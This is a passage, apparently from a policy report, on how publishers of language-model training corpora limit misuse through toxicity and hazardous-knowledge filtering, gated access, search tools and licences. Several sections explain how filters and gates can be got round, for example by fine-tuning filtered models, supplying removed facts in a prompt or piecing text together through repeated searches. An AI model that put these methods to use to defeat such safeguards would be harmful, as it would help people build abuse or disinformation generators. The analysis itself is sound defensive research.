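IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, so pressure from corporate customers may encourage disclosure. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

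Smaller groups still publish entire corpora. SomaliWeb and SYNTH both appeared in 2026.

The index measures what companies disclose and doesn't show why they withhold the rest. Copyright is a plausible reason. Wan and colleagues point to continuing litigation, including a lawsuit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could give copyright holders evidence for further claims. Competition is another plausible reason, since a rival could learn from a company's choice of sources and cleaning methods. Wan and colleagues also note that little is known about the terms on which companies license text from news publishers and online platforms.

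Concern about misuse is a less convincing explanation for withholding a corpus when a company publishes its models' weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, yet averaged only 30 on the index. If preventing hate speech or fabricated news were the main concern, withholding the ready-to-use weights would do more good than withholding the corpus.

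## Filtering harmful text before release

A research group can remove text it considers harmful before publishing a corpus. Filtering leaves most of the corpus available for research. It can also protect people who don't want abusive text, but stopping people who seek it out is harder.

### How a filter works

The publisher first decides how much text to judge at a time. This can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single token, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

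The simplest test is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words that a program searches for in each text. The Google researchers who made C4 used a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words," originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) reports that a single listed word was enough to remove a whole document. Because the list includes "sex," it can remove medical articles as well as pornography.

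A toxicity classifier takes more of the wording into account. It learns from examples that people or other models have labelled, then gives each new text x a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1. The publisher chooses a threshold τ and removes the text if

s(x) > τ

A low threshold catches more hateful text but also removes more harmless text. The documentation for Perspective, Google's classifier, recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the purpose, as Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. *IF-GUIDE* used 0.25 with a different classifier, Detoxify. Classifiers distribute their scores differently, so the same threshold can be strict with one and lenient with another.

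Once a sentence has been flagged, the publisher decides whether to delete only that sentence or the whole document. Deleting only the sentence keeps the rest of the document but can leave a gap. A report on a hate crime, for example, might lose the quotation that explains why the police treated it as one. Deleting the whole document avoids such gaps but loses more harmless text.

Researchers have also tried converting hateful text into a harmless version. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) does this and then fine-tunes models on the result. But the method relies on a model that generates hate speech, which the researchers made by training a small open-weight model on a public hate speech dataset.

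### How a low error rate removes harmless text

Hateful text is rare in most corpora, so a filter that seldom makes mistakes can still remove more harmless documents than hateful ones. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are hateful. The table uses invented error rates to compare two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
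| Hateful documents caught | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| Hateful documents removed | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 19,900 | 1,990 |
| Hateful documents left in the corpus | 500 | 2,000 |
| Hateful share of everything removed | 18% | 60% |

The last row comes from the formula

hateful share = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

where h is the share of hateful documents in the corpus, r the share of them that the filter catches and f the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. At the low threshold, the filter is right about 98% of harmless documents, yet more than four in five of the documents it removes are harmless.

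Filtering errors tend to fall on particular kinds of writing, so losing 2% of the harmless text matters more than it would if the errors were spread evenly.

Long documents are one example. If each sentence has a probability f of triggering a false alarm, and one alarm removes the whole document, a harmless document of n sentences has a probability of removal of

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.001, this is about 2% for a document of 20 sentences and 39% for one of 500. C4 shows a similar pattern. Dodge and colleagues published versions of the corpus with and without the blocklist. Based on their sizes, the blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for those that stayed. Differences in subject matter may explain some of this gap.

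### Whose text the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 documents removed from C4 and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of the removed documents that contained "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

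They also estimated which variety of English each document was in. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents. The labelling software was trained on tweets and US census data, so its labels for web pages are rough. But the removal rate for African American English was almost seven times the rate for White-aligned English, a gap too large to dismiss as labelling error.

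Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web corpora. Blocklists remove harmless text and miss hostility that contains no listed word, such as innuendo.

In a more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in several filters. They ran C4's blocklist, a list of slurs and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The slur list flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%, compared with 5.7%) because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people. A publisher using only the slur list would therefore remove little harmless text about transgender people but would also miss much of the abuse against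 them.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' overall error rate. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgments.

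None of the four filters flagged a political passage claiming that Democrats were bringing in large numbers of foreigners "using the guise of asylum". An annotator wanted to keep it because removing it would lose a political point of view, but other readers might see it as propaganda against migrants, and no filter threshold can settle that disagreement.

### Classifiers in Dolma and later corpora

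Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion English tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, has an unusually well-documented toxicity filter. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers on a public collection of labelled comments, one to detect hate and the other sexual or otherwise explicit material. They ran both on every sentence of the web text and deleted those that scored above a threshold.

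Before choosing the threshold, the researchers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on text filtered at two very different toxicity thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while 0.0004, which filters out sentences with even a trace of suspected toxicity, removed between 29.1% and 34.9%.

The models generally did better on standard tests after stricter filtering. The researchers still chose the looser threshold of 0.4 because they needed about 3 trillion tokens and their other filters were also removing a lot of text. The filters overlapped less than they had expected, as text that failed one often passed the others. For later versions, they planned to start with more web pages so they could use stricter thresholds.

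A third of the web text is unlikely to have been hateful or explicit, so the stricter filter must have removed a lot of other material. Its better results may therefore have come as much from removing poor writing, advertising or other junk as from removing toxicity. In the 2026 audit, Dolma's classifier flagged a harmless description of how doctors examine warts that the other three filters passed.

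Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens, needed a different classifier. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025, *Common Corpus*) chose its sources mainly for copyright reasons, using only public-domain or openly licensed material. They filtered for toxicity separately because the public-domain books and periodicals are mostly at least 80 years old and contain language that readers would now find unacceptable. A classifier for modern internet comments might not recognize insults from 1880, or might misread ordinary words whose meaning has changed. They trained their classifier, Celadon, which has about 140 million parameters, on 2 million samples labelled by a language model.

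Choosing sources is a kind of filtering. Langlais and colleagues describe FineWeb2, another multilingual corpus, as mostly web crawl text. They compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest websites in the related FineWeb and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped. A publisher who chooses archives over web crawls avoids much of the abuse on modern forums but takes on the prejudices of earlier periods. Kocur, for example, warns about antisemitic output from Polish models.

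Publishers of corpora in smaller languages have fewer filtering tools. For example, C4's English blocklist and Dolma's English classifiers would have been of little use for SomaliWeb, and building a Somali classifier might require the unfiltered corpus.

### What filtering does to the trained model

Longpre and colleagues directly measured how filtering affects models. They filtered C4 and the Pile in various ways and trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. To filter for toxicity, they removed documents that Perspective scored above one of five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried removing the least toxic documents.

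Removing toxic documents from the training data made the models less likely to generate toxic text, but also worse at standard tests and at identifying toxic text. Removing the least toxic documents instead made them better at identifying it. A moderation team therefore has reason to want some of the text that a chatbot maker would remove. Li and colleagues also found that toxic text can be useful in training, because including some 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress later.

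The drop in test scores seems to conflict with Dolma's results, where stricter filtering improved scores, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Dolma's filter deleted sentences, while Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents and fine-tuned each model before testing it. They also used different classifiers. Neither result shows how toxicity filtering would affect a large model today.

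Longpre and colleagues filtered out low-quality text with a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. This improved test scores but substantially increased toxic output. The Pile's books, which scored high for both quality and toxicity, help explain this result. Good writing is therefore a poor guide to whether text is safe, and even publishers of edited news corpora should measure toxicity instead of assuming that it is low.

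### Removing hazardous knowledge

The best evidence that filtering can hinder misuse comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether removing text related to biological weapons would keep a model from learning about them, even if someone later tried to teach it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

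The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, almost 92% of the pretraining documents, pass without further checks. A classifier can then check the rest and return harmless biology documents to the corpus. The most thorough use of both stages added only 0.83% to training compute.

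The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its precision would be lower on web text, where relevant documents are rarer than in the test set, which had more than a third. Used alone, the blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Combined with the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, it removed only 0.94%.

The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that relates to weapons but is not itself dangerous. In one version, where the models judged each of four answers separately, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the model with the strictest filtering scored 24%, about what guessing would achieve. In a multiple-choice version, the scores were 43% and 35%, so some knowledge or skill at guessing remained. The average score on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

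O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, whereas fine-tuning usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps. They acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to do that could train for longer.

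The protection failed when the user supplied the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer to each question, the models answered well. Combining the filter with later safety training helped, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant text.

The Chinese company Moonshot has used a similar method on a much larger commercial model. In October 2026, it announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

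Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the released model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts probably affected that later training, and the result is weak evidence about filtering a pretraining corpus. A model may also use general programming skill to work out how to exploit a flaw, and Moonshot did not want to remove that skill.

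### Why the biology results may not apply to hate speech

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of a model's training documents. Hate speech depends much less on such facts, and they doubt that filtering works for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which require none. They also tested another group's models, which had been trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still draw harmful answers from them.

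The difference in supply between biology text and hateful text may matter even more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker might struggle to find good text for fine-tuning, noting that the biology dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. But hateful text is free and plentiful, as the /pol/ corpus shows, and even a small collection can be enough for fine-tuning.

Hate speech is also short, so a user can supply in a prompt what the filter removed. An explanation of a laboratory technique may take pages, but a slur, a stereotype and several examples of the desired style fit into one prompt. Filtering had the same weakness in the test with scientific abstracts.

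Filtering might still remove some knowledge that matters to extremists, such as the group jargon that GPT-3 had picked up. This would inconvenience a casual user, but a member of the group would already know the jargon and could provide it to the model.

Filtering does even less to prevent fabricated news, because a model can learn the form of a news story from accurate reports alone, and removing those would defeat the purpose of releasing a news corpus. A blocklist could also do harm, since accurate reporting on racist attacks often quotes the attackers, and models trained without such reporting may be worse at recognizing abuse.

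Filtering is much more useful against accidental harm than against deliberate misuse. A school using a model trained on a filtered corpus would probably see fewer slurs, but someone building a successor to GPT-4chan could easily add back the kind of text the filter removed.

### Filters that point to harmful text

Publishing a filter can help people find the text it removes. Anyone can use a toxicity classifier to keep only the documents it scores as most toxic, much as Gehman and colleagues did to collect toxic text for their fine-tuning experiment.

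The danger depends partly on how precise the filter is. In the invented example above, 18% of the documents removed at the low threshold were hateful, compared with 60% at the high one. The high threshold removes less harmless text, but the documents it removes are also a more concentrated source of hate speech for someone who wants to train a model to generate it.

Publishers differ on whether to release the text they filter out. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed "in an abundance of caution." But they published their filtering code, and the web corpus they started from is also public. Someone with enough computing power could therefore repeat much of the filtering and keep the rejected documents, so withholding them mainly adds work for that person.

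Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without blocklist filtering, so anyone can identify the 30 million documents that the list removed. Other researchers can therefore check whose writing was lost. The removed text is of little use to people who want to misuse it, because much of it is harmless or merely sexual.

Soldaini and colleagues published Dolma's filtering tools and the list of 26,123 Reddit forums they had excluded because Reddit had banned them or they contained explicit material. The list could direct someone to hateful forums in an archive of old Reddit posts, but the researchers had compiled it largely from existing lists of banned forums, so publishing it probably adds little risk. The Common Corpus project released Celadon with its training samples. The samples make it easier to build better classifiers for old texts, but they also give users a set of toxic passages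 that are already labelled.

Keeping filters secret would make errors like C4's much harder to discover. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that publishers release their word lists with figures on how often each list flags text about different groups. A publisher who considers the removed text too dangerous to share could still report removal rates by dialect, subject and source, and let outside researchers inspect a sample under supervision.

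## Gated access and search without download

Gated access lets people use a corpus only after they identify themselves, accept terms or get approval. It can keep out some misusers and leave a record of who received the text. Supervised inspection by outside researchers is one kind, and the loosest is an online form that approves everyone who completes it. Some publishers review each application or require a signed agreement with the applicant's university, and a few let people search a corpus without giving them a copy.

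### Automatic approval

The Allen Institute for AI required users to complete a form before they could access the first release of Dolma. On the dataset's Hugging Face page, Soldaini and colleagues asked users for their name, organization, state or country, email address and intended use. Users also ticked three boxes to accept the licence terms, let the institute use their details for legal notices and administration, and certify that their answers were true. They then received access automatically.

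Nobody had to read the answers before a download began. Someone planning a hate speech generator could enter "linguistics research" as the intended use and start downloading. The form took users a minute or two to complete and required almost no work from the institute, which checked only that users had filled in the fields and ticked the boxes.

It may still have had some effect. An employee who gave a real name and organization left a record of accepting the terms, and the institute could contact them if a problem came up. A false certification could also count against someone caught misusing the corpus. But the institute would first have to find that person, which would be difficult if they had given an invented name and a disposable email address.

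Stricter checks would not have protected much either. About 84% of Dolma's 3.1 trillion tokens came from Common Crawl, either directly or through C4, and anyone could get both elsewhere without filling in the form. Since the institute had also published its cleaning tools, the form mainly controlled access to the finished corpus.

The institute classed Dolma as a "medium risk artifact," and this classification determined its licence terms. The label doesn't show whether the main concern was hate speech, privacy or copyright, though the page linked to a form for requesting removal of personal data.

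### Review by the author

Applicants for RealNews, the news corpus used to train Grover, have to contact a person. The University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset* requires a name, an affiliation, a job title and a purpose. Describing their plans in more detail is optional, although a reviewer would probably learn most from that answer.

Applicants also agree to use the corpus only for research or education, and not for malicious purposes such as spreading disinformation. They may not profit from it or pass it on, and they accept full responsibility for the consequences of using it.

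According to Zellers and colleagues' code repository, *Grover* (2019), applicants submit the form and then message the author on Twitter or by email. They need a Google Cloud account before the author can give them access. This procedure leaves a record of each applicant's stated purpose and of the account that received the data.

A human reviewer can look up an affiliation or ask a follow-up question, which an automatic form can't do. But the reviewer can't check what an applicant intends, so a propagandist with a plausible university address could get access. Neither the form nor the repository lists approval criteria, the number of people who applied, the number the author refused, or any checks after the download.

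The terms may restrict honest users more than dishonest ones. The rule against profit would bar a company from selling a fabricated-news detector built with the corpus, but would hardly deter someone willing to lie about spreading disinformation. Because users may not share the corpus, researchers who want to check a published result must apply for access themselves, and their access depends on one busy person continuing to answer messages.

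### Grover's model and corpus

Zellers and colleagues at first used the same form to restrict the largest Grover model to researchers too. On 17 September 2019 they made the model freely downloadable but kept the form for RealNews.

Zellers and colleagues concluded in the *Grover* repository that there was "little harm" in releasing their model fully. They thought it had little use outside research, partly because it was expensive to run and people could already try it in an online demonstration. Several months had also passed since they first published the paper, and other groups had released large language models in the meantime, including a copy of GPT-2 that Brown University students had published the month before.

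These reasons are specific to the model, and the repository doesn't explain why people still had to submit a form to get the corpus. If the aim was to prevent fabricated news, the result was odd, because a propagandist could now download a finished news generator without applying but still needed permission to get its training text. The repository also contained the code for rebuilding RealNews from Common Crawl, so the form could only keep the corpus from propagandists who lacked about $10,000 for cloud computing or the skill to run the code.

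Copyright may be a better explanation, since news publishers own the articles in RealNews, but the form never mentions it. The form explicitly rules out only malicious use and profit.

### A signed agreement

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre at the University of Cambridge uses a much stricter procedure for ExtremeBB, its collection of posts from extremist forums. *ExtremeBB* (Vu, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes 53.5 million posts from 12 forums, including the white supremacist site Stormfront, forums for misogynist "incels" and sites that organize harassment. The text resembles that in the /pol/ corpus, which anyone could download.

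Applicants must have their project approved by their own institution's ethics committee and sign an agreement with the Centre. They may use the posts only for research and must make their results public. Any leak breaches the agreement, including a leak through a carelessly published model from which someone could extract the posts.

That last condition is unusual because it covers models as well as copies of the text. A model could learn the forums' style and prejudices without reproducing any posts. The rule on leaks might not cover such a model, but using it to post abuse would still violate the research-only condition.

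Wilson, Vu and colleagues (2024) add in *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism* that users must tell the Centre who has access to the data and what publications are based on it. Approved users receive each new version automatically, so the Centre makes its main check before it grants access, even though the collection keeps growing.

This procedure gives the Centre more leverage than an online form does. A university that signs a contract has a reputation and money to lose, and it can discipline an employee who breaks the terms. The ethics committee is also a second group that can question the project.

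### How the Cambridge agreements work in practice

The Centre's own account, *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025), reports that 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries had signed up for at least some of its data. ExtremeBB, which had grown to 71.5 million posts on 17 forums, accounted for 86 requests and had contributed to twelve publications.

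Pankow and colleagues do not report how many applicants the Centre turned down. Their survey went only to people who had completed an agreement, so it missed anyone who gave up or whose university refused to sign. They acknowledge this bias. The survey therefore can't show whether gated access stopped any misusers or how much legitimate research it prevented.

About 83% of the successful applicants who answered the question were satisfied with the application form, but 23% were dissatisfied with the response time. One doctoral student sent a reminder, thinking the Centre had forgotten the application. Some delays come from the applicant's own university, whose lawyers may need to negotiate the agreement. The Centre also has to pay for data collection and storage, and its director called funding the biggest challenge.

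A dataset with strict access controls can still be useful. Pankow and colleagues cite research showing that people use the Centre's datasets much more than most openly available computer security datasets. This evidence is mainly about CrimeBB, a larger collection on cybercrime with 314 requests, but it suggests that researchers will accept paperwork to get text they can't easily collect themselves.

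The review also shows how hard it is to follow up with users. Of the 452 survey invitations Pankow and colleagues sent to current and former users, 74 (about 16%) were undeliverable. They suspect that many of the intended recipients were junior researchers who had changed institutions. Such a person might still have the posts on an old laptop, and the Centre would have no current address for them.

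Tracing publications was also difficult, even though users had a duty to report them. Pankow and colleagues first tried to match the list of users to academic profiles, but many profiles were incomplete or belonged to other people with the same name. They then searched Google Scholar for the Centre's name and supplemented the results with its internal records. If the Centre struggles to find work that users publish under their own names, it has little chance of noticing secret misuse.

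The requirement for ethics approval excludes people without an institution. Dahir, who built SomaliWeb as an independent researcher, would presumably have no ethics committee to ask. Neither might journalists, small charities and volunteer moderators. Academics could also be excluded if their universities have no staff to handle such contracts. A propagandist who was refused access could use the /pol/ corpus instead.

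### Copies after approval

People granted access to a gated download can pass the files on to others. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gating downloadable systems technically unreliable because researchers in the same circles share things with one another. A publisher can't fully monitor whether users share their login details or send files to a colleague. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier because it makes sharing harder.

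The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each one independently had a 1% chance of leaking a copy (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% for 10 recipients and 58% for 86, the number of requests for ExtremeBB. One public copy lets anyone bypass the gate, as happened when a user put GPT-4chan on the Internet Archive. Solaiman gives another example from 2022, when someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. Both cases involve models, which tend to attract more public attention than corpora.

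### Different rules for different sources

A large corpus can contain sources that need different rules. BigScience, a year-long research workshop with more than 1,000 participants, faced this problem with ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus it built to train the language model BLOOM. ROOTS combines 498 datasets in 46 human and 13 programming languages.

*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed an international organization to manage text that can train language models. Data providers would sign agreements with the institutions that host their data, specifying what people may use it for. The people who hold rights in each source would have a say in the rules, rather than one central owner setting them for the whole corpus.

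BigScience carried out only part of this plan. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that the project could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets (45%) after considering licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) describe this release as gated and say that users commit to the workshop's ethical charter. Researchers who wanted the full corpus could apply to join BigScience's data group on Hugging Face.

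This approach lets a publisher release harmless sources without waiting for a decision on difficult ones. But examining every source and negotiating with its owner takes a lot of work, and the approach needs an organization that lasts. BigScience's governance structure operated only during the workshop, so it could not provide permanent staff to handle complaints or check how people used the text.

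Asking users to commit to an ethical charter has much the same weakness as Dolma's tick boxes. The charter may influence people who care about it, but someone who plans to misuse the corpus can agree to it without meaning to follow it.

### Searching ROOTS

BigScience members also built a public search engine for the entire corpus, including the parts that most people could not download. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes how the engine limited each result to 128 words, hid email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and labelled each result with its source dataset and document.

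The tool offered two kinds of search. The default search ranked passages by how well their words matched the query, giving more weight to rare words. For an exact phrase, the tool used a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in such a list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. A corpus of 1.6 trillion bytes takes about

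log₂(1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 41

halvings, which makes searching it practical.

The host bears the cost of providing search. The indexes for the default search alone took up 2.5 terabytes, more than the corpus itself, and Hugging Face provided the machines. Users could search without an institutional affiliation, approval or technical skill.

Piktus and colleagues used the tool to look for text that might lead a model to produce falsehoods or prejudice. They found at least five passages wrongly arguing that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They also gave BLOOM the opening "Two Muslims walked into" ten times, and four of its continuations mentioned guns or death. When they searched ROOTS for "Two Muslims", they found that many passages from the web-crawled part mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. Ten continuations are too few to measure BLOOM's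 bias, but the web-crawled passages are a plausible source of it.

Users could also flag a result and explain how it might infringe someone's privacy or copyright. Piktus and colleagues intended these reports mainly for future research on governance. They hoped that later projects using ROOTS would honour removal requests, but users had no guarantee that anyone would act on a report.

### The limits of search

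A search engine is useful for looking up a known phrase, but it is a poor way to measure a whole corpus. With only 128-word results, Gehman and colleagues could not have measured how much of OpenWebText was toxic, and Dodge and colleagues could not have audited C4's blocklist. Searchers must also know what to look for, so they can easily miss hostility expressed in innuendo or unfamiliar slang. A host could overcome some of these limits by running approved researchers' programs on its own machines and returning only the results, though its staff would have to check each program.

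Piktus and colleagues say the short results give users no practical way to rebuild the corpus. This is convincing for ROOTS as a whole, because they divided it into 2.17 billion passages, and copying them all at one new passage a second would take about 69 years.

This argument is less convincing for a small part of the corpus. At the same speed, a program could collect 30,000 passages, or up to 3.8 million words, in just over eight hours. Someone could search for slurs and save the results as fine-tuning material. A persistent user might also piece together a full document by searching for the last few words of each result to reveal the words that follow. At about 60 new words per search, a 700-word article would take around 12 searches. A host can slow both methods by limiting each person's searches. Someone looking for hateful text would also have easier sources.

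Other search tools give less text or require more permission. Piktus and colleagues mention an interface to the Pile that shows only how often terms occur. These counts give a misuser almost nothing to train on, but they also don't show researchers whether a slur appears in an attack or in a report condemning one. C4 has a search engine too, but it doesn't restrict access to the text because people can also download the corpus.

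The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre offers a tool called PostCog for searching ExtremeBB and its other collections, but only to people who have signed an agreement. They can filter posts by forum or date and export the results. Half of the users who answered the Centre's survey had tried it, including many with the skills to handle the raw files. A search tool can therefore save honest researchers a lot of work even when it isn't meant to restrict their access to the text.

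### Why publishers restrict access

Publishers often gate a corpus for reasons that have little to do with hate speech or fabricated news. Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons for withholding training data, and associates misuse more with the code and settings that help people replicate a model. BigScience, for example, chose which parts of ROOTS to distribute based on licences, privacy and custodians' wishes.

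Vu and colleagues require an agreement to prevent misuse of ExtremeBB, but the danger they name is that some posts may identify people or be illegal. They do not discuss someone training a hate speech generator, though their terms would restrict it. Of these four corpora, only RealNews has a form that explicitly forbids using the text to spread disinformation.

The reason for restricting access matters because imperfect restrictions can still protect privacy. If only 86 researchers have a forum member's posts, rather than everyone on the internet, fewer people can recognize and harass that person. The number of copies matters less for preventing misuse, because one propagandist with a copy, or with similar text from another source, can build a generator and publish its output to everyone.

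## Licences and usage terms

A licence states what recipients may do with a corpus, while access controls limit who can obtain it. Publishers attach licences even to corpora that anyone can download, and a few of these licences forbid uses such as spreading disinformation. These clauses leave the text itself unchanged, so they work only if users comply or someone can enforce them.

### What the publisher of a corpus can license

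The publisher of a web corpus seldom owns the articles, posts and books in it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) explains that some countries give a compiler rights in the arrangement of a collection. The European Union, for example, has a special database right. But these rights don't allow the compiler to change the terms on the texts themselves.

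If a research group collects 10,000 newspaper articles, someone who copies the whole collection may need permission from both the group and the newspapers. But someone who downloads the same articles from the newspapers' websites doesn't need the group's permission and isn't bound by its rules on misuse.

A publisher can also set terms by contract. A user who clicks "I agree" accepts terms that can cover matters outside copyright, such as how a trained model may be used. However, the contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not bind someone who gets the files from a friend.

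Data licences often both license rights and form a contract. The Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-BY), whose text appears on Hugging Face, licenses copyright and database rights and is also "an agreement in contract."

### Attribution, non-commercial and use-restricting licences

ODC-BY lets anyone copy, change and share a dataset for any purpose, as long as they credit the source. A propagandist could train a model on an ODC-BY corpus to generate fabricated news without breaking the licence, except perhaps by failing to give credit.

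Non-commercial licences, such as the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC, forbid commercial use. They are poorly suited to preventing hate speech or fabricated news, because a government's disinformation campaign or a hate group's bots may not be commercial. They also forbid a company from using the corpus to build hate speech detection software for sale.

Use-restricting licences allow most activities, including commercial ones, but list forbidden purposes. They address misuse more directly than other licences do, but they are hard to enforce because nobody can tell from a copy of the corpus how its holder plans to use it.

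### The ImpACT licences

In 2023, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which built Dolma, wrote the ImpACT licences, which restrict use. AI2 (2023) argued in its August newsletter that regulation could help prevent harmful uses of AI but would take time, and that institutions needed something in the meantime. GeekWire reports that the idea came from Alvaro Herrasti, an AI2 researcher who had proposed a "software license for the common good" at an AI2 hackathon in 2022.

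Under ImpACT, a user's rights depend on how risky an item is, not on whether it is a dataset or a model. A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rates each item as low, medium or high risk. GeekWire gives the example of public data and health data, which are both datasets but differ greatly in the harm they could cause.

AI2's plain-language summary sets out the rights and duties at each level. A derivative is something made from the licensed item, such as a filtered version of a corpus.

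| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May use the item and make derivatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May pass on the item itself | Yes | No | No |
| May pass on derivatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must avoid the forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must report on derivatives | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

Anyone who passes on a derivative must forbid the same uses in an enforceable agreement with the next user, who must do the same in turn. Anyone passing on a derivative must also keep the credit and copyright notices. Offering a derivative through a website counts as passing it on.

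Users had to complete and publish a Derivative Impact Report before releasing a derivative. The form took a few minutes and asked for a name, an email address, the intended use and how the user developed the derivative. AI2 relied on users to answer honestly. To encourage openness, it added a rule that anyone who sued another user over the contents of that user's report would lose their own licence. A propagandist would be unlikely to file a truthful report, but the reports could have shown what other users were building.

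A user who breaks the terms has 30 days after written notice to correct the violation. If they don't, AI2 can end the licence, and the user must delete every copy of the item and stop using any derivative that violates the list of forbidden uses. AI2 may also publicly name a user who violated that list.

Public naming could damage a university or a company, but would hardly worry the anonymous owner of a fake news site. The 30 days are also long compared with many disinformation campaigns. A campaign that began three weeks before an election would be over before the deadline, even if AI2 sent its notice on the first day.

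### The clauses on disinformation and hate

AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) and *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) contain the same list of forbidden uses. The list covers military weapons and surveillance, real-time biometric identification by police in public places, and attempts to predict who will commit a crime. It has no clause against hate speech or harassment and no general ban on false information.

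The clause closest to a ban on fabricated news forbids generating or spreading content "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated." Most propagandists would break it, since they want readers to think a journalist wrote the story. But the clause would allow a false story that was clearly labelled, and a shopkeeper who posted a machine-generated product description without a label would break it.

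The terms mention misinformation and bias against disadvantaged groups only in a clause that requires users to take precautions against these harms when a system makes decisions without a human. The clause doesn't stop a person from using a model to write abuse and posting it themselves.

A generator of racist posts could therefore comply with the list by labelling every post as machine-written. The licence separately requires users to obey the law, which would rule out some of those posts in countries that ban hate speech.

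Other licences are stricter than ImpACT on harassment and false information. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) compared ImpACT with six other licences that restrict use. All six had a clause against harassing or bullying people, and most also banned false information meant to deceive or harm.

Both ImpACT agreements date from January 2024, five months after AI2 released Dolma as a medium-risk item, so Dolma's original terms may have been worded differently. AI2's summary, though, describes a single list for all three risk levels.

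### Whether a trained model is a derivative

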